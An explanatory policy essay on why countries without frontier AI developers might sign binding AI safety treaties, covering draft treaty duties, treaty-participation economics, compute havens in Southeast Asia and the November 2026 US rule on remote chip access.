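# Why states with little frontier AI stake would sign binding safety regimes

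## What would a country without frontier AI be asked to sign?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, program, reason and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed several treaties that would put their development under international law. Nearly all the countries that might join are low-stake states, meaning they have no frontier developer and little prospect of one.

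Such a country has little prospect of building frontier AI because the necessary computing power and expertise are scarce. Training a frontier model takes a vast amount of compute, the processing power of specialised chips, most of which are in large data centres. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) counted 2,708 named contributors to six leading models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. They put the technical staff of all the top AI companies at around 5,000. All six developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and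 Scher and colleagues guess that the next country would need a couple of years to catch up.

Countries with little stake in building frontier AI are still exposed to its dangers. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, list the main ones as cyberattacks, fake content, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of human control over an AI system, and they argue that borders cannot contain any of these. A hospital in Lima runs much the same software as a hospital in Ohio and is open to the same AI-assisted intrusion, probably with fewer people to repair the damage. Even the world's strictest law on training frontier models would not reduce the danger if Peru passed it, because nobody trains them there.

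Low-stake states bring different things to a treaty and can be sorted into three kinds. A compute host, such as Malaysia, has large AI data centres on its territory, often ones that foreign firms own or rent. A deployment market, such as Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, hosts few data centres but uses a lot of AI. The third kind is small states that are neither, such as San Marino and most Pacific island countries. A country that is both a compute host and a deployment market would carry both sets of duties.

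### The duties in the drafts

Two proposals give a fair idea of the range. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, drafted a full fifteen-article agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and recommended a milder treaty that would let companies keep developing powerful models as long as public auditors found the risk acceptable.

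Both proposals centre on limits to training. Under the superintelligence draft, each party must ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a threshold that between 50 and 100 existing models had already crossed by mid-2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance notice, with all code and data open to examination, and written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom could refuse. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Scholefield and colleagues would instead have national AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced models) set and revise the threshold. Developers above it would have to let auditors examine the model, their security and their risk management, and governments would have to stop any project whose model failed. Other proposals in their review would require a licence for large runs.

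For a country that hosts compute, the heavier duties concern the chips. The superintelligence draft covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, common AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, a party would have to find every such cluster on its soil, gather them into declared facilities and hand over a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers, which it would update every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power meters would monitor the chips continuously, and if monitoring fell short, the operator would have to switch them off. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. But the host government would be responsible for meeting all these duties, even for chips that belong to a foreign company and serve customers abroad.

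The milder treaty relies more on paperwork. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, would have to verify their customers' identities and report how much compute each one uses, so that a regulator could spot a large training run. Governments would supplement these reports with customs and financial records, remote sensing and inspections.

Duties for countries that only use AI are much lighter. Scholefield and colleagues want companies to report harmful incidents and citizens to have a way to do so, but they present this as groundwork that governments could lay before any treaty exists. The power they propose to pause an unsafe model would take effect where the developer is based. The closest thing to a duty for the buyer's government comes from a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, described in the review. An international body would certify that states meet safety standards,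 and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The superintelligence draft would require little of countries that only use AI, because people there could keep using today's models. The less visible drawback is that the models on sale there would largely stop improving.

Some duties in the superintelligence draft would apply to every party, whatever it hosts. Each would have to outlaw restricted research, which includes work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, and name an agency to enforce the ban. Each would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If the agreement's Executive Council called for a surprise inspection, a party would have to open the suspected site within 24 hours. The article on "protective actions" may be the hardest to accept. As a last resort, a party could sabotage, seize or bomb hardware that someone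 was using to pursue superintelligence, and the other parties would promise not to treat a measured action of this kind as a provocation or retaliate against it.

Low-stake states would also give up most of their say. The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, which could add others. Amendments would take effect once the council agreed on them, and other parties could only make recommendations. In return, the council's members would pay the regular budget, so a state outside the council would owe no dues.

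| Duty | Compute host | Deployment market | Small state that is neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, license or report training runs | Applies in full | Applies to the few local clusters large enough | Usually idle |
| Declare data centres, register chips | Heavy and continuous | Light: universities, banks, ministries | Often a nil return |
| Admit inspectors | Permanent presence | Visits to a few sites | Surprise inspections only |
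| Report cloud customers' compute | Heavy | Light | Idle |
| Report incidents | Applies | The largest share of reports | Applies, with few cases |
| Keep unsafe models off the market | Applies | Its main contribution | Applies, with little effect on developers |
| Ban restricted research, run an agency | Applies | Applies | Applies |

### Duties that would lie idle

A country with no large data centre could promise to cap frontier training, monitor chip factories, check cloud customers and house resident inspectors without giving up anything it now does. But how many of these duties would require nothing of the country depends on where the drafters set the compute threshold, and the proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

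Sixteen H100s, at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They reach 10^22 FLOP in roughly a week and 10^24 in two years, which is why the superintelligence draft leaves clusters of that size alone. A run of 10^21 FLOP, the lowest threshold, takes them about 18 hours, so a university laboratory in a middling country could break a treaty that used it over a weekend. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the highest threshold, would take twenty years, which puts a violation out of the laboratory's reach.

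Registering chips would reach further than capping training runs. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building are enough to make a covered cluster, so a country without a large data centre could still have something to declare. A national university, a bank or a weather service might own that much, and under the superintelligence draft it might have to move its machines into a larger monitored facility and use them remotely. Even a country with no covered clusters would need someone to check import and sales records before it could credibly say so.

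Duties that are idle when a state signs could later apply to it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year as methods improve. If the ban on research failed to stop this, the size of cluster worth monitoring would shrink at the same rate, from 16 chips to fewer than two within two years. In an urgent case, the treaty's technical body could tighten the thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the change would need the council's approval. A small state would have little influence over how much of its own equipment the treaty came to cover.

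The research ban, by contrast, would take effect on the first day, because it applies to people rather than machines. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Their draft would require all three governments to stop the work, even if the second country had no covered chips.

### The law as it stands

No treaty in force imposes any of these duties, whether limits on training frontier models, an international register of AI chips or inspections of data centres. Finke (2026) still treats such an agreement as hypothetical, with its terms open. On frontier safety, governments have agreed only to declarations and voluntary commitments. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding. It treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk and keeps systems that break its rules off the EU market.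 Because it is EU legislation, a country outside the union can copy it or adapt to it but cannot accede to it.

One AI treaty already exists. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Its preamble refers to signatories beyond the organisation's own members (Council of Europe, 2024). According to Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, the purpose is to keep activities across the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. That covers much that matters to a country that only uses AI, such as how a ministry may use software to make decisions about people, but it does not cover compute thresholds, chip registers or the testing of frontier models for dangerous abilities.

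The exemptions take the convention further from frontier safety. Article 3 leaves out national defence and allows a party to exempt activities that protect its national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore not normally cover a frontier model in training, the stage that the proposed treaties aim to control. Governments can also choose how to address private companies under the convention. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them directly, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

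A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general obligations first and leaves the details to later protocols, as the UN climate convention of the 1990s did. Some of the researchers in the review by Scholefield and colleagues favour this form for frontier AI because it lets states commit themselves before the technical questions are settled. A low-stake state would sign early, give up little by signing, and find out later what the protocols require.

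States with little stake in frontier AI will evidently sign a treaty about AI if it requires no inspectors and no inventory of chips. The Council of Europe's convention requires neither, and the Dutch Treaty Database, in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 20 states and the EU as signatories, most recently Albania in June 2026. Few of the 20 have a frontier developer. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed, and so have three of the world's smallest states, Andorra and San Marino on the opening day and Liechtenstein in February 2025. China and the African states have not signed, and Uruguay is the only signatory from Latin America.

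Ratification is the step by which a state agrees to be bound, and the EU is the only signatory to have taken it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). According to Wahl, the treaty enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The Dutch list shows no ratifications by member states, so the only binding treaty on AI is not yet in force.

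## When does signing pay for such a country?

If the United States and China stopped their companies from building a dangerous model, Paraguay would be safer whether or not it had signed anything. Economists call such a benefit a public good because everyone can enjoy it and one country's enjoyment leaves no less for the others. A country that enjoys the benefit without helping to provide it is a free rider. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues expect free riding on AI safety because those who take precautions bear the whole cost but receive only part of the benefit.

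International law does little to stop a country from staying out of a treaty. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett (2000) distinguishes compliance, whether members keep a treaty's rules, from participation, whether a country joins. Under customary law, a state must keep the treaties it has joined but is free not to join.

### How large a treaty can hold itself together

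With no authority above them, countries will stay in a treaty only if leaving would make them worse off. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) uses a simple model to show how many members such a treaty can keep. All countries are alike, and each can make an effort, such as limiting its companies' training runs. The effort costs that country c and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of b. Because c is larger than b, no country makes the effort alone. Treaty members decide together and make the effort only if it leaves them better off. Countries outside the treaty never make the effort.

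With k members, each gains k·b and gives up c, so the members act only if k·b ≥ c. The stable treaty has the smallest k that meets this condition. If c = 10 and b = 3, k is four.

| Members | Net gain to each if all members make the effort | What the members do | What each non-party gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | Nothing | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | Make the effort | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | Make the effort | 15 |

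If one of the four members left, the other three would stop making the effort and the leaver would get 0 instead of 2, so each member stays. A fifth country would get 5 by joining but already gets 12 outside, so it stays out. If all 190 countries in the world made the effort, each would have a net gain of 560. With four members, the members get 2 each and the other 186 countries get 12 each, a total of about 2 percent of the possible gain.

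Members of a larger treaty might try to hold it together by threatening to stop cooperating if anyone left. Barrett objects that the threat would not be credible. If all 190 countries had joined and one then left, the remaining 189 would each get 557 by continuing and nothing by stopping, so they would renegotiate and agree to continue. The threat works in the four-member treaty because the three remaining countries would lose by continuing.

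A treaty can keep many members only if a country's cost of cooperating (c) is many times larger than the benefit each country gets from one country's cooperation (b). In one of Barrett's examples, c is 149, b is 1 and there are 150 countries. All of them join, and each has a net gain of 1. The model therefore allows nearly universal membership only where cooperation achieves little.

Governments can also attract members by lowering their demands. Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024) surveys climate models in which each country chooses how much effort to make and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. If members set the terms that are best for the group, at most three countries join. If they give one another's interests only a weight w, between 0 and 1, up to 1 + 2/w countries join, or 21 when w is 0.1. Each of the 21 makes the same effort as each of the three, so the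 shallower treaty achieves seven times as much. That total is still only a tenth of what the 21 would achieve if they gave one another's interests full weight. Harstad contrasts the Kyoto Protocol, under which 37 countries accepted binding emission cuts, with the Paris Agreement, whose 195 signatories chose their own pledges.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Karp and Simon's *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (2012) traces the small-treaty result to the particular cost and benefit curves that earlier economists used, and Harstad notes that other curves can produce large treaties. Payments can also increase membership. In Dutta and Mateen's *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency* (2025), a climate treaty includes at most three countries without payments and half of all countries when members can pay non-members. If non-members can pay as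 well, full membership becomes possible. Barrett is more sceptical because someone has to enforce the payments. He argues that the hard part of the ozone treaty was holding rich countries to the payments that made joining attractive to poor ones.

### The sum for one country

Low-stake states differ from the United States and China, and from one another, so a model of identical countries cannot show which of them would sign. For a single state, the condition can be written as:

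Δp·L + S + X ≥ C + H

The terms on the left are the gains from signing. Δp is the fall in the risk of disaster that the country's own membership causes, and L is what the country would lose in a disaster. S is the side payments, meaning money, technology or access that others give it so that joining leaves it better off. X is the loss it avoids by not being excluded, for instance if members refuse to sell chips to non-parties. On the right, C is the cost of complying, and H is the income the country forgoes from serving those who want to evade the rules, such as rent from an AI company that would use its data centres to avoid inspections elsewhere.

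A country has an incentive to free ride when its Δp is small. Even if a treaty halved the risk of disaster, Δp for Paraguay could be close to zero, because the treaty would have achieved nearly as much without it.

A hypothetical small state with no large data centres would spend C = $1m a year on an office that files returns and receives inspectors. It has no evaders to serve, so H = 0, and its membership barely changes the risk. It will sign if side payments and the benefit of avoiding exclusion together come to about $1m a year.

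The compute host has both more to gain and more to lose from signing. Its membership reduces its own expected losses by Δp·L = $50m, but complying costs C = $10m and turning evaders away costs H = $300m. To break even, it needs $310m − $50m = $260m from side payments and avoided exclusion.

For the price of enrolling that one host, a treaty fund could enrol 260 small states, more than there are countries in the world, but it would gain little safety. Small states are cheap to enrol because they have no large data centres, and leaving them out would do little harm for the same reason. The host's data centres make it both expensive to enrol and dangerous to leave out. Negotiators could therefore collect many signatures while missing most of the countries that matter.

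Other countries may still gain from paying the host to sign. If the host would bear 1 percent of the world's losses in a disaster, its own gain of $50m implies a gain of about $5bn for the world. The other countries would together receive $4.95bn of that gain for $260m. However, each would prefer the others to pay, so they also face a free-rider problem.

The compensation a host would need to sign would also change as the treaty grew. Each new member leaves evaders with fewer places to go, so H rises for the hosts still outside. The last compute haven, a host that attracts business because rules binding elsewhere do not apply there, could need the most compensation to join. But exclusion makes joining more attractive as membership grows, because being shut out by sixty countries hurts more than being shut out by six. Barrett argues that once members use trade sanctions, each country prefers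 to join if enough others have.

### Whose absence matters

How much one country can change the risk depends on how countries' efforts combine. Suppose three countries make efforts of 5, 3 and 0, and the third raises its effort to 1. If safety depends on the sum of their efforts, it rises from 8 to 9. If it depends on the weakest link, meaning the smallest effort, it rises from 0 to 1 for every country. If it depends on the best shot, meaning the largest effort, it stays at 5.

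Blomquist and colleagues find all three patterns in AI safety. They class shared standards for testing models as summed effort and compare them to the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, which needed both producing and consuming countries. They class basic monitoring as weakest-link and compare it to disease surveillance, because an outbreak in one unwatched place can spread everywhere. Their best-shot example is a breakthrough in mathematically proving that a system behaves as intended, which one laboratory could make and everyone could then use.

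The duties in the draft treaties fall mainly into the first two groups. A ban on training dangerous models is a weakest-link good, because one country that allows the training can undo the restraint of all the others. Only countries with enough compute can do this, so San Marino's absence would not weaken the ban today, though it might if the compute needed to train a dangerous model kept falling. Incident reporting is closer to summed effort. Every country's reports add information, and the absence of a large deployment market leaves a bigger gap than the absence of a small state.

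Treating a ban as a weakest-link good complicates the second worked case. Suppose ten hosts are willing to serve evaders. When the first signs, the evaders move to the other nine, and the risk hardly falls. Blomquist and colleagues call this movement of developers to places with lighter rules "regulatory flight". Risk falls most when the last host signs, but by then that host is likely to have the most business to lose. The $50m benefit in the example is therefore plausible only if most other hosts have signed or are about to.

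Hosts in this position might agree to sign together even though none would sign first. In slides on climate policy, Barrett (2016) argues that the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination. A treaty that takes effect only after the main hosts have ratified it would use that strength in coordination. The more common rule, which requires a minimum number of ratifications, would be less effective if small states could meet the minimum.

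### Motives the formula leaves out

Governments also sign treaties for reasons that are hard to quantify. One is to gain influence over a treaty's later rules, which members usually help to write. Blomquist and colleagues warn that developing countries could be shut out of long-term decisions about AI if they are not represented early. How much influence members gain depends on the treaty, and under the superintelligence draft it would be very little, because the council makes the decisions.

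Status probably matters more to states that otherwise get little attention, which may be part of the reason Andorra and San Marino signed the Council of Europe's AI convention so quickly. Custom also encourages signing. Barrett writes that states are expected to cooperate, though not obliged to join any particular treaty, and that they wish to behave as others do. These pressures can bring every country into a treaty without adding much safety. In his account, all of them can join and still free ride, because together they have agreed to do too little.

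Some motives work against signing. Blomquist and colleagues report a concern that safety rules could slow the economic growth developing countries expect from AI, much as those countries feared in climate talks that emission limits would hold back their industry. A finance minister could include the lost growth in C but would struggle to estimate it.

Fear of catastrophe can hold an agreement together between the powers that build frontier AI. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips with built-in controls, model two such powers, each of which could secretly break the agreement and race ahead. They value continued cooperation at 1, winning the race at U, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe at 0. Cheating does not pay as long as

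U × (1 − p) × q < 1

where p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and q is the chance that whoever cheats first wins it. With U = 1.5 and p = 0.1, the agreement holds unless a cheater expects to win at least 74 percent of the time. If p is above one third, no chance of winning is high enough to make cheating worthwhile.

A low-stake state is not in that race, so the model does not describe its choice. Its fear enters the signing condition through L. A country that valued its survival at $200bn would break even on a $1m yearly cost if its signature cut the annual risk by one in 200,000. Even that reduction is probably optimistic for most small states. Their governments might sign anyway to put pressure on the United States and China, but they would be counting on an effect the formula cannot measure.

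### Does good compliance show that treaties work?

States generally keep the treaties they join, but scholars disagree about what this shows. In the early 1990s, the legal scholar Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes observed that states mostly complied even though they seldom faced punishment for breaches. They concluded that most breaches come from unclear texts, a lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and that technical help, openness and better ways of settling disputes improve compliance more than sanctions do.

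Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, called this view the managerial school and objected that its evidence had a selection problem. They imagined a school-board member who counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts. The orchestras in her own district rehearse 75 percent less than before but make no more mistakes than those in the other district, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier pieces. Downs and his coauthors argued that governments likewise choose treaties they can keep without much trouble.

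Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. To show why depth matters, they give an example of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5 percent survives if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and need longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. They acknowledge that their measure is crude, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty.

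Barrett replied that both sides had neglected participation. To test the managerial view, he assumed that every state keeps its promises, and found that free riding still limited the treaty. The four-member example above makes the same assumption, and 186 countries still stay out. He also argued that a treaty that can stop members from leaving can easily stop them from cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left. On this view, Downs and colleagues were right that most treaties fall well short of full cooperation, but weak enforcement against members may not be the main reason.

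The depth argument is especially strong for states with no large data centres. A ban on frontier training would not require them to change anything, so even fifty years of perfect compliance would not show that the ban worked. The managerial school may still be right about how such states are likely to fail. A small ministry might miss a deadline because nobody knows how to check chip imports, and staff training or a modest grant could solve that. But a host that gives up $300m a year has a reason to cheat that training would not remove.

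## What is lost if countries that host data centres stay out?

A developer can rent chips in another country almost as easily as at home. If the other country has not joined the treaty, no inspector has a right to know what the chips are being used for.

### How a developer would train abroad

A company in a member state could train a model above the treaty's limit by renting chips in a country that has not signed, perhaps through a reseller to keep its name off the operator's books. It would send its training data and code there, and its engineers could manage the run from the member state over an encrypted connection. Fifteen trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models learn from, take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes each, which fits on three large hard drives. After training, the company would copy back the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Three trillion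 weights at two bytes each take up 6 terabytes, which a one-gigabit office line can carry in about 13 hours.

The company could also leave the model abroad and sell access to it. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Compressed to one byte per weight, the same model fits in the memory of eleven of Nvidia's B300 chips, so two standard eight-chip servers can run a copy. Serving millions of customers would take thousands of chips, but a criminal group that wanted a model no auditor would approve could run it on two servers.

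The Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba already train models abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*. American rules at the time let them lease the hardware as long as a compliant foreign company owned and managed it.

A treaty could make such a run illegal for the company, as the superintelligence draft's research ban would. Enforcing the ban would be harder because the evidence, including the operator's customer records, chip activity and power readings, would be in the host country. Only a host that signed the draft would have to register the chips and allow cameras and meters, so a non-party could withhold this information. Inspectors in the developer's home country would find only an office, an encrypted connection and perhaps an invoice from a reseller. They might eventually notice that the company's new model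 was too capable to have been trained on its declared chips, but only after it had been built.

Developers seem to value being harder to observe. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries to ones in the United States because Washington can gather intelligence more easily on US soil. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas in August 2026.

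A host's absence would also harm members less directly. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the superintelligence draft, expects non-parties to need costly monitoring even when they do nothing wrong, and some members might secretly move research to them. Companies outside the treaty could undercut those that bear its costs, which would give companies in undecided countries a reason to lobby against joining.

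### How large a haven would have to be

A training run of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundred times the ceiling in the superintelligence draft. A chip about as fast as an H100 can perform 10^15 operations a second. If the run achieves 40 percent of that speed, each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), so the run needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kW per chip, including a share of the servers and cooling, they draw about 45 MW.

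A developer who spread the same run over a year would need only about 8,000 chips and 11 MW. Using newer chips would also reduce the number needed. A B300 performs roughly two and a half times as many operations a second as the chip in the calculation, so about 13,000 B300s could finish the run on the original schedule.

Several host countries have existing or planned sites on this scale. In May 2025, Nvidia said it would supply 18,000 of its GB300 chips, which are about as fast as B300s, for the first phase of a project by Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. The same month, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. The Malaysian conglomerate YTL has planned a campus of up to 500 MW in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore.

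In November 2026, Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, dropped a $150m deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Nvidia's B300 chip rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October. At that price, $150m buys about 19 million chip-hours, or 9,000 chips for 90 days. At 40 percent use, those chips would perform about 7 × 10^25 operations in that time. Long contracts usually cost less per hour than the going rate, so the deal may have covered more chip-hours.

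| Site or deal | Size | Share of a 10^26 run it could complete in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 32,000 H100-class chips, 45 MW | 1 |
| Moonshot's dropped deal in Indonesia | About 9,000 B300s, if rented for 90 days | 0.7 |
| Humain's first phase, Saudi Arabia | 18,000 GB300s | 1.4 |
| First phase in Abu Dhabi | 200 MW | 4.4 |
| YTL's planned campus in Johor | Up to 500 MW | 11 |

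The last two rows assume that every megawatt powers AI chips of the kind in the example. This may overstate the AI computing capacity of a campus that also does other work, and it understates the capacity of one with newer chips, which do more work per watt. Either way, one medium-sized building in one non-party would be enough to serve as a haven.

### What Chinese developers already do

The best evidence that hosts can serve this purpose comes from Chinese companies getting round American export controls. The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China and also restricts sales to Chinese companies abroad. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5* (2026) dates the licence requirement for their foreign subsidiaries to November 2023. But until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips owned by others. An investor quoted in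 China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) described chips sitting in Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

The Carnegie Endowment concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor. The evidence on Moonshot is weaker. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, accused it of using GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

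Nobody publishes figures on how much of a host's capacity serves foreign developers. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32 percent of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a Chinese owner or tenant. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63 percent. In Malaysia and Thailand, the share is above 45 percent. She also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing power rented abroad makes up 23 percent of China's total in 2026. Two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand is for data centres in Southeast Asia, which would therefore supply about 15 percent of the computing power Chinese companies use.

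These companies wanted chips they could not buy and were not trying to escape a safety inspector. Beijing has no reason to stop them today, but it would try to under a treaty that China had joined. But a company could use the same kind of lease, reseller and encrypted connection to escape inspection.

### The American rule on remote access

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has tried to close this route without asking the hosts to sign anything. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the controls in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre supplying significant compute to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if only the company's ultimate parent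 is based there. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

The control's threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from an American law firm. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 such chips, which draw about 1 MW. Those chips would take more than ten years to complete a 10^26 run but only about 39 days to reach 10^24, the ceiling in the superintelligence draft. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the control by spreading a customer's work across several connected buildings.

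The rule also covers chips already outside the United States. An operator that starts serving a Chinese customer above the threshold needs a licence even if its chips arrived earlier for another purpose. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Separately, advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient is an American-owned company. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these five countries because it considers the risk of diversion there high. It also threatens penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

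Early signs suggest the rule is having an effect. Moonshot dropped its Indonesian deal within days. The Business Times reports that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* that by 24 November the rent on a B300 had fallen 7 percent, to $7.19 an hour, and Asian data centres were trying to sell their capacity to American customers. The fall in rent over a few weeks may have other causes, but the dropped deal is hard to explain without the rule.

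As a safety measure, though, the rule has a large gap, because it depends on where the customer is based and not on how dangerous the model is. An American company could train a model in Johor without a licence, while a Chinese company next door would need one to train the same model. The rule would not give any safety institute the right to examine either model.

Taking a finished model home from the host country is even less restricted. An American rule of January 2025 would have controlled the export of closed model weights from training runs above 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Cloud providers were supposed to ask whether a customer intended to export the finished model, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. tightens controls on advanced computing chips and global AI diffusion* (2025). Washington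 never enforced that rule, and the new rule repeals it.

### How much would move?

Tax havens offer a long record of what companies do when rules differ between countries. In *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), the economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinational companies shifted 36 percent of the profits they made abroad to tax havens in 2015. Their evidence was that foreign-owned companies were far more profitable than local ones in low-tax countries, but less profitable than local ones in high-tax countries.

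Factories are harder to move than profits, which can shift without any equipment being moved. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr's *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015) compared trade before and after countries accepted emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol. The carbon content of those countries' imports from countries without limits rose by about 8 percent. Steelworks and cement kilns did not relocate, but some production shifted.

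Compute probably falls between the two. A data centre, like a factory, takes years and a lot of money to build, but once it exists, a customer can move work there overnight, like a bank deposit. The 23 percent of Chinese compute rented abroad is closer to the profit figure than to the Kyoto one. The Chinese figure may overstate how much compute a safety treaty would push abroad, because American controls deny all Chinese companies the best chips at home, whereas a limit on frontier training would affect only a handful of developers. But the share that moves matters less for AI than for tax, because a finance ministry can still tax the other 95 percent of profits if 5 percent escape, while a handful of developers moving abroad would be enough to break the treaty.

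The history of tax havens is a more specific warning. From 2009, the G20 pressed havens to sign agreements to share information about foreigners' accounts. Niels Johannesen and Zucman found in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014) that a typical agreement cut the deposits that residents of the partner country held in the haven by about 11 percent. Most of that money moved to havens that had no agreement with the depositors' country, so the least cooperative havens gained business.

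AI developers have already looked for new hosts. On 12 November, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) described Chinese companies hurrying to rent foreign capacity before Washington tightened its rules. According to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026), Moonshot had been looking for Nvidia chips in Europe through neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The new American control applies to data centres everywhere, so Moonshot cannot escape it by moving from Indonesia to Europe. If only some hosts signed a treaty, a developer could avoid its rules by moving to a country that had not signed.

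### What limits a haven

To become a compute haven, a country that declines to sign also needs a grid with 45 MW to spare around the clock, which would rule out many small island states. Nearly all that electricity turns into heat, so the building needs cooling equipment of the same capacity, and often water. The price of power is a smaller obstacle. Running at 45 MW for ninety days uses about 97 gigawatt-hours, which costs roughly $10m at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, while the chips would cost $1bn at the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s.

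Anyone who puts $1bn of chips in a country runs the risk that a new government will join the treaty, cut off the power or seize the machines. Lenders face the same risk, and Southeast Asia's data centres depend on them. Garcia Herrero counts $48bn in syndicated loans since 2023, and the largest known lenders are the region's own banks. A host that investors expect to become a haven might find it harder to borrow.

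Slow connections matter less for training a model than for running it, because they only delay the delivery of the data and the weights. A chatbot's customers notice delays at once, and a country with a single undersea cable could lose its connection altogether. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists small allocations, queues and little freedom to customise the system as drawbacks of renting. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips working together for months, so a developer that can rent only small, scattered allocations may not be able to finish one.

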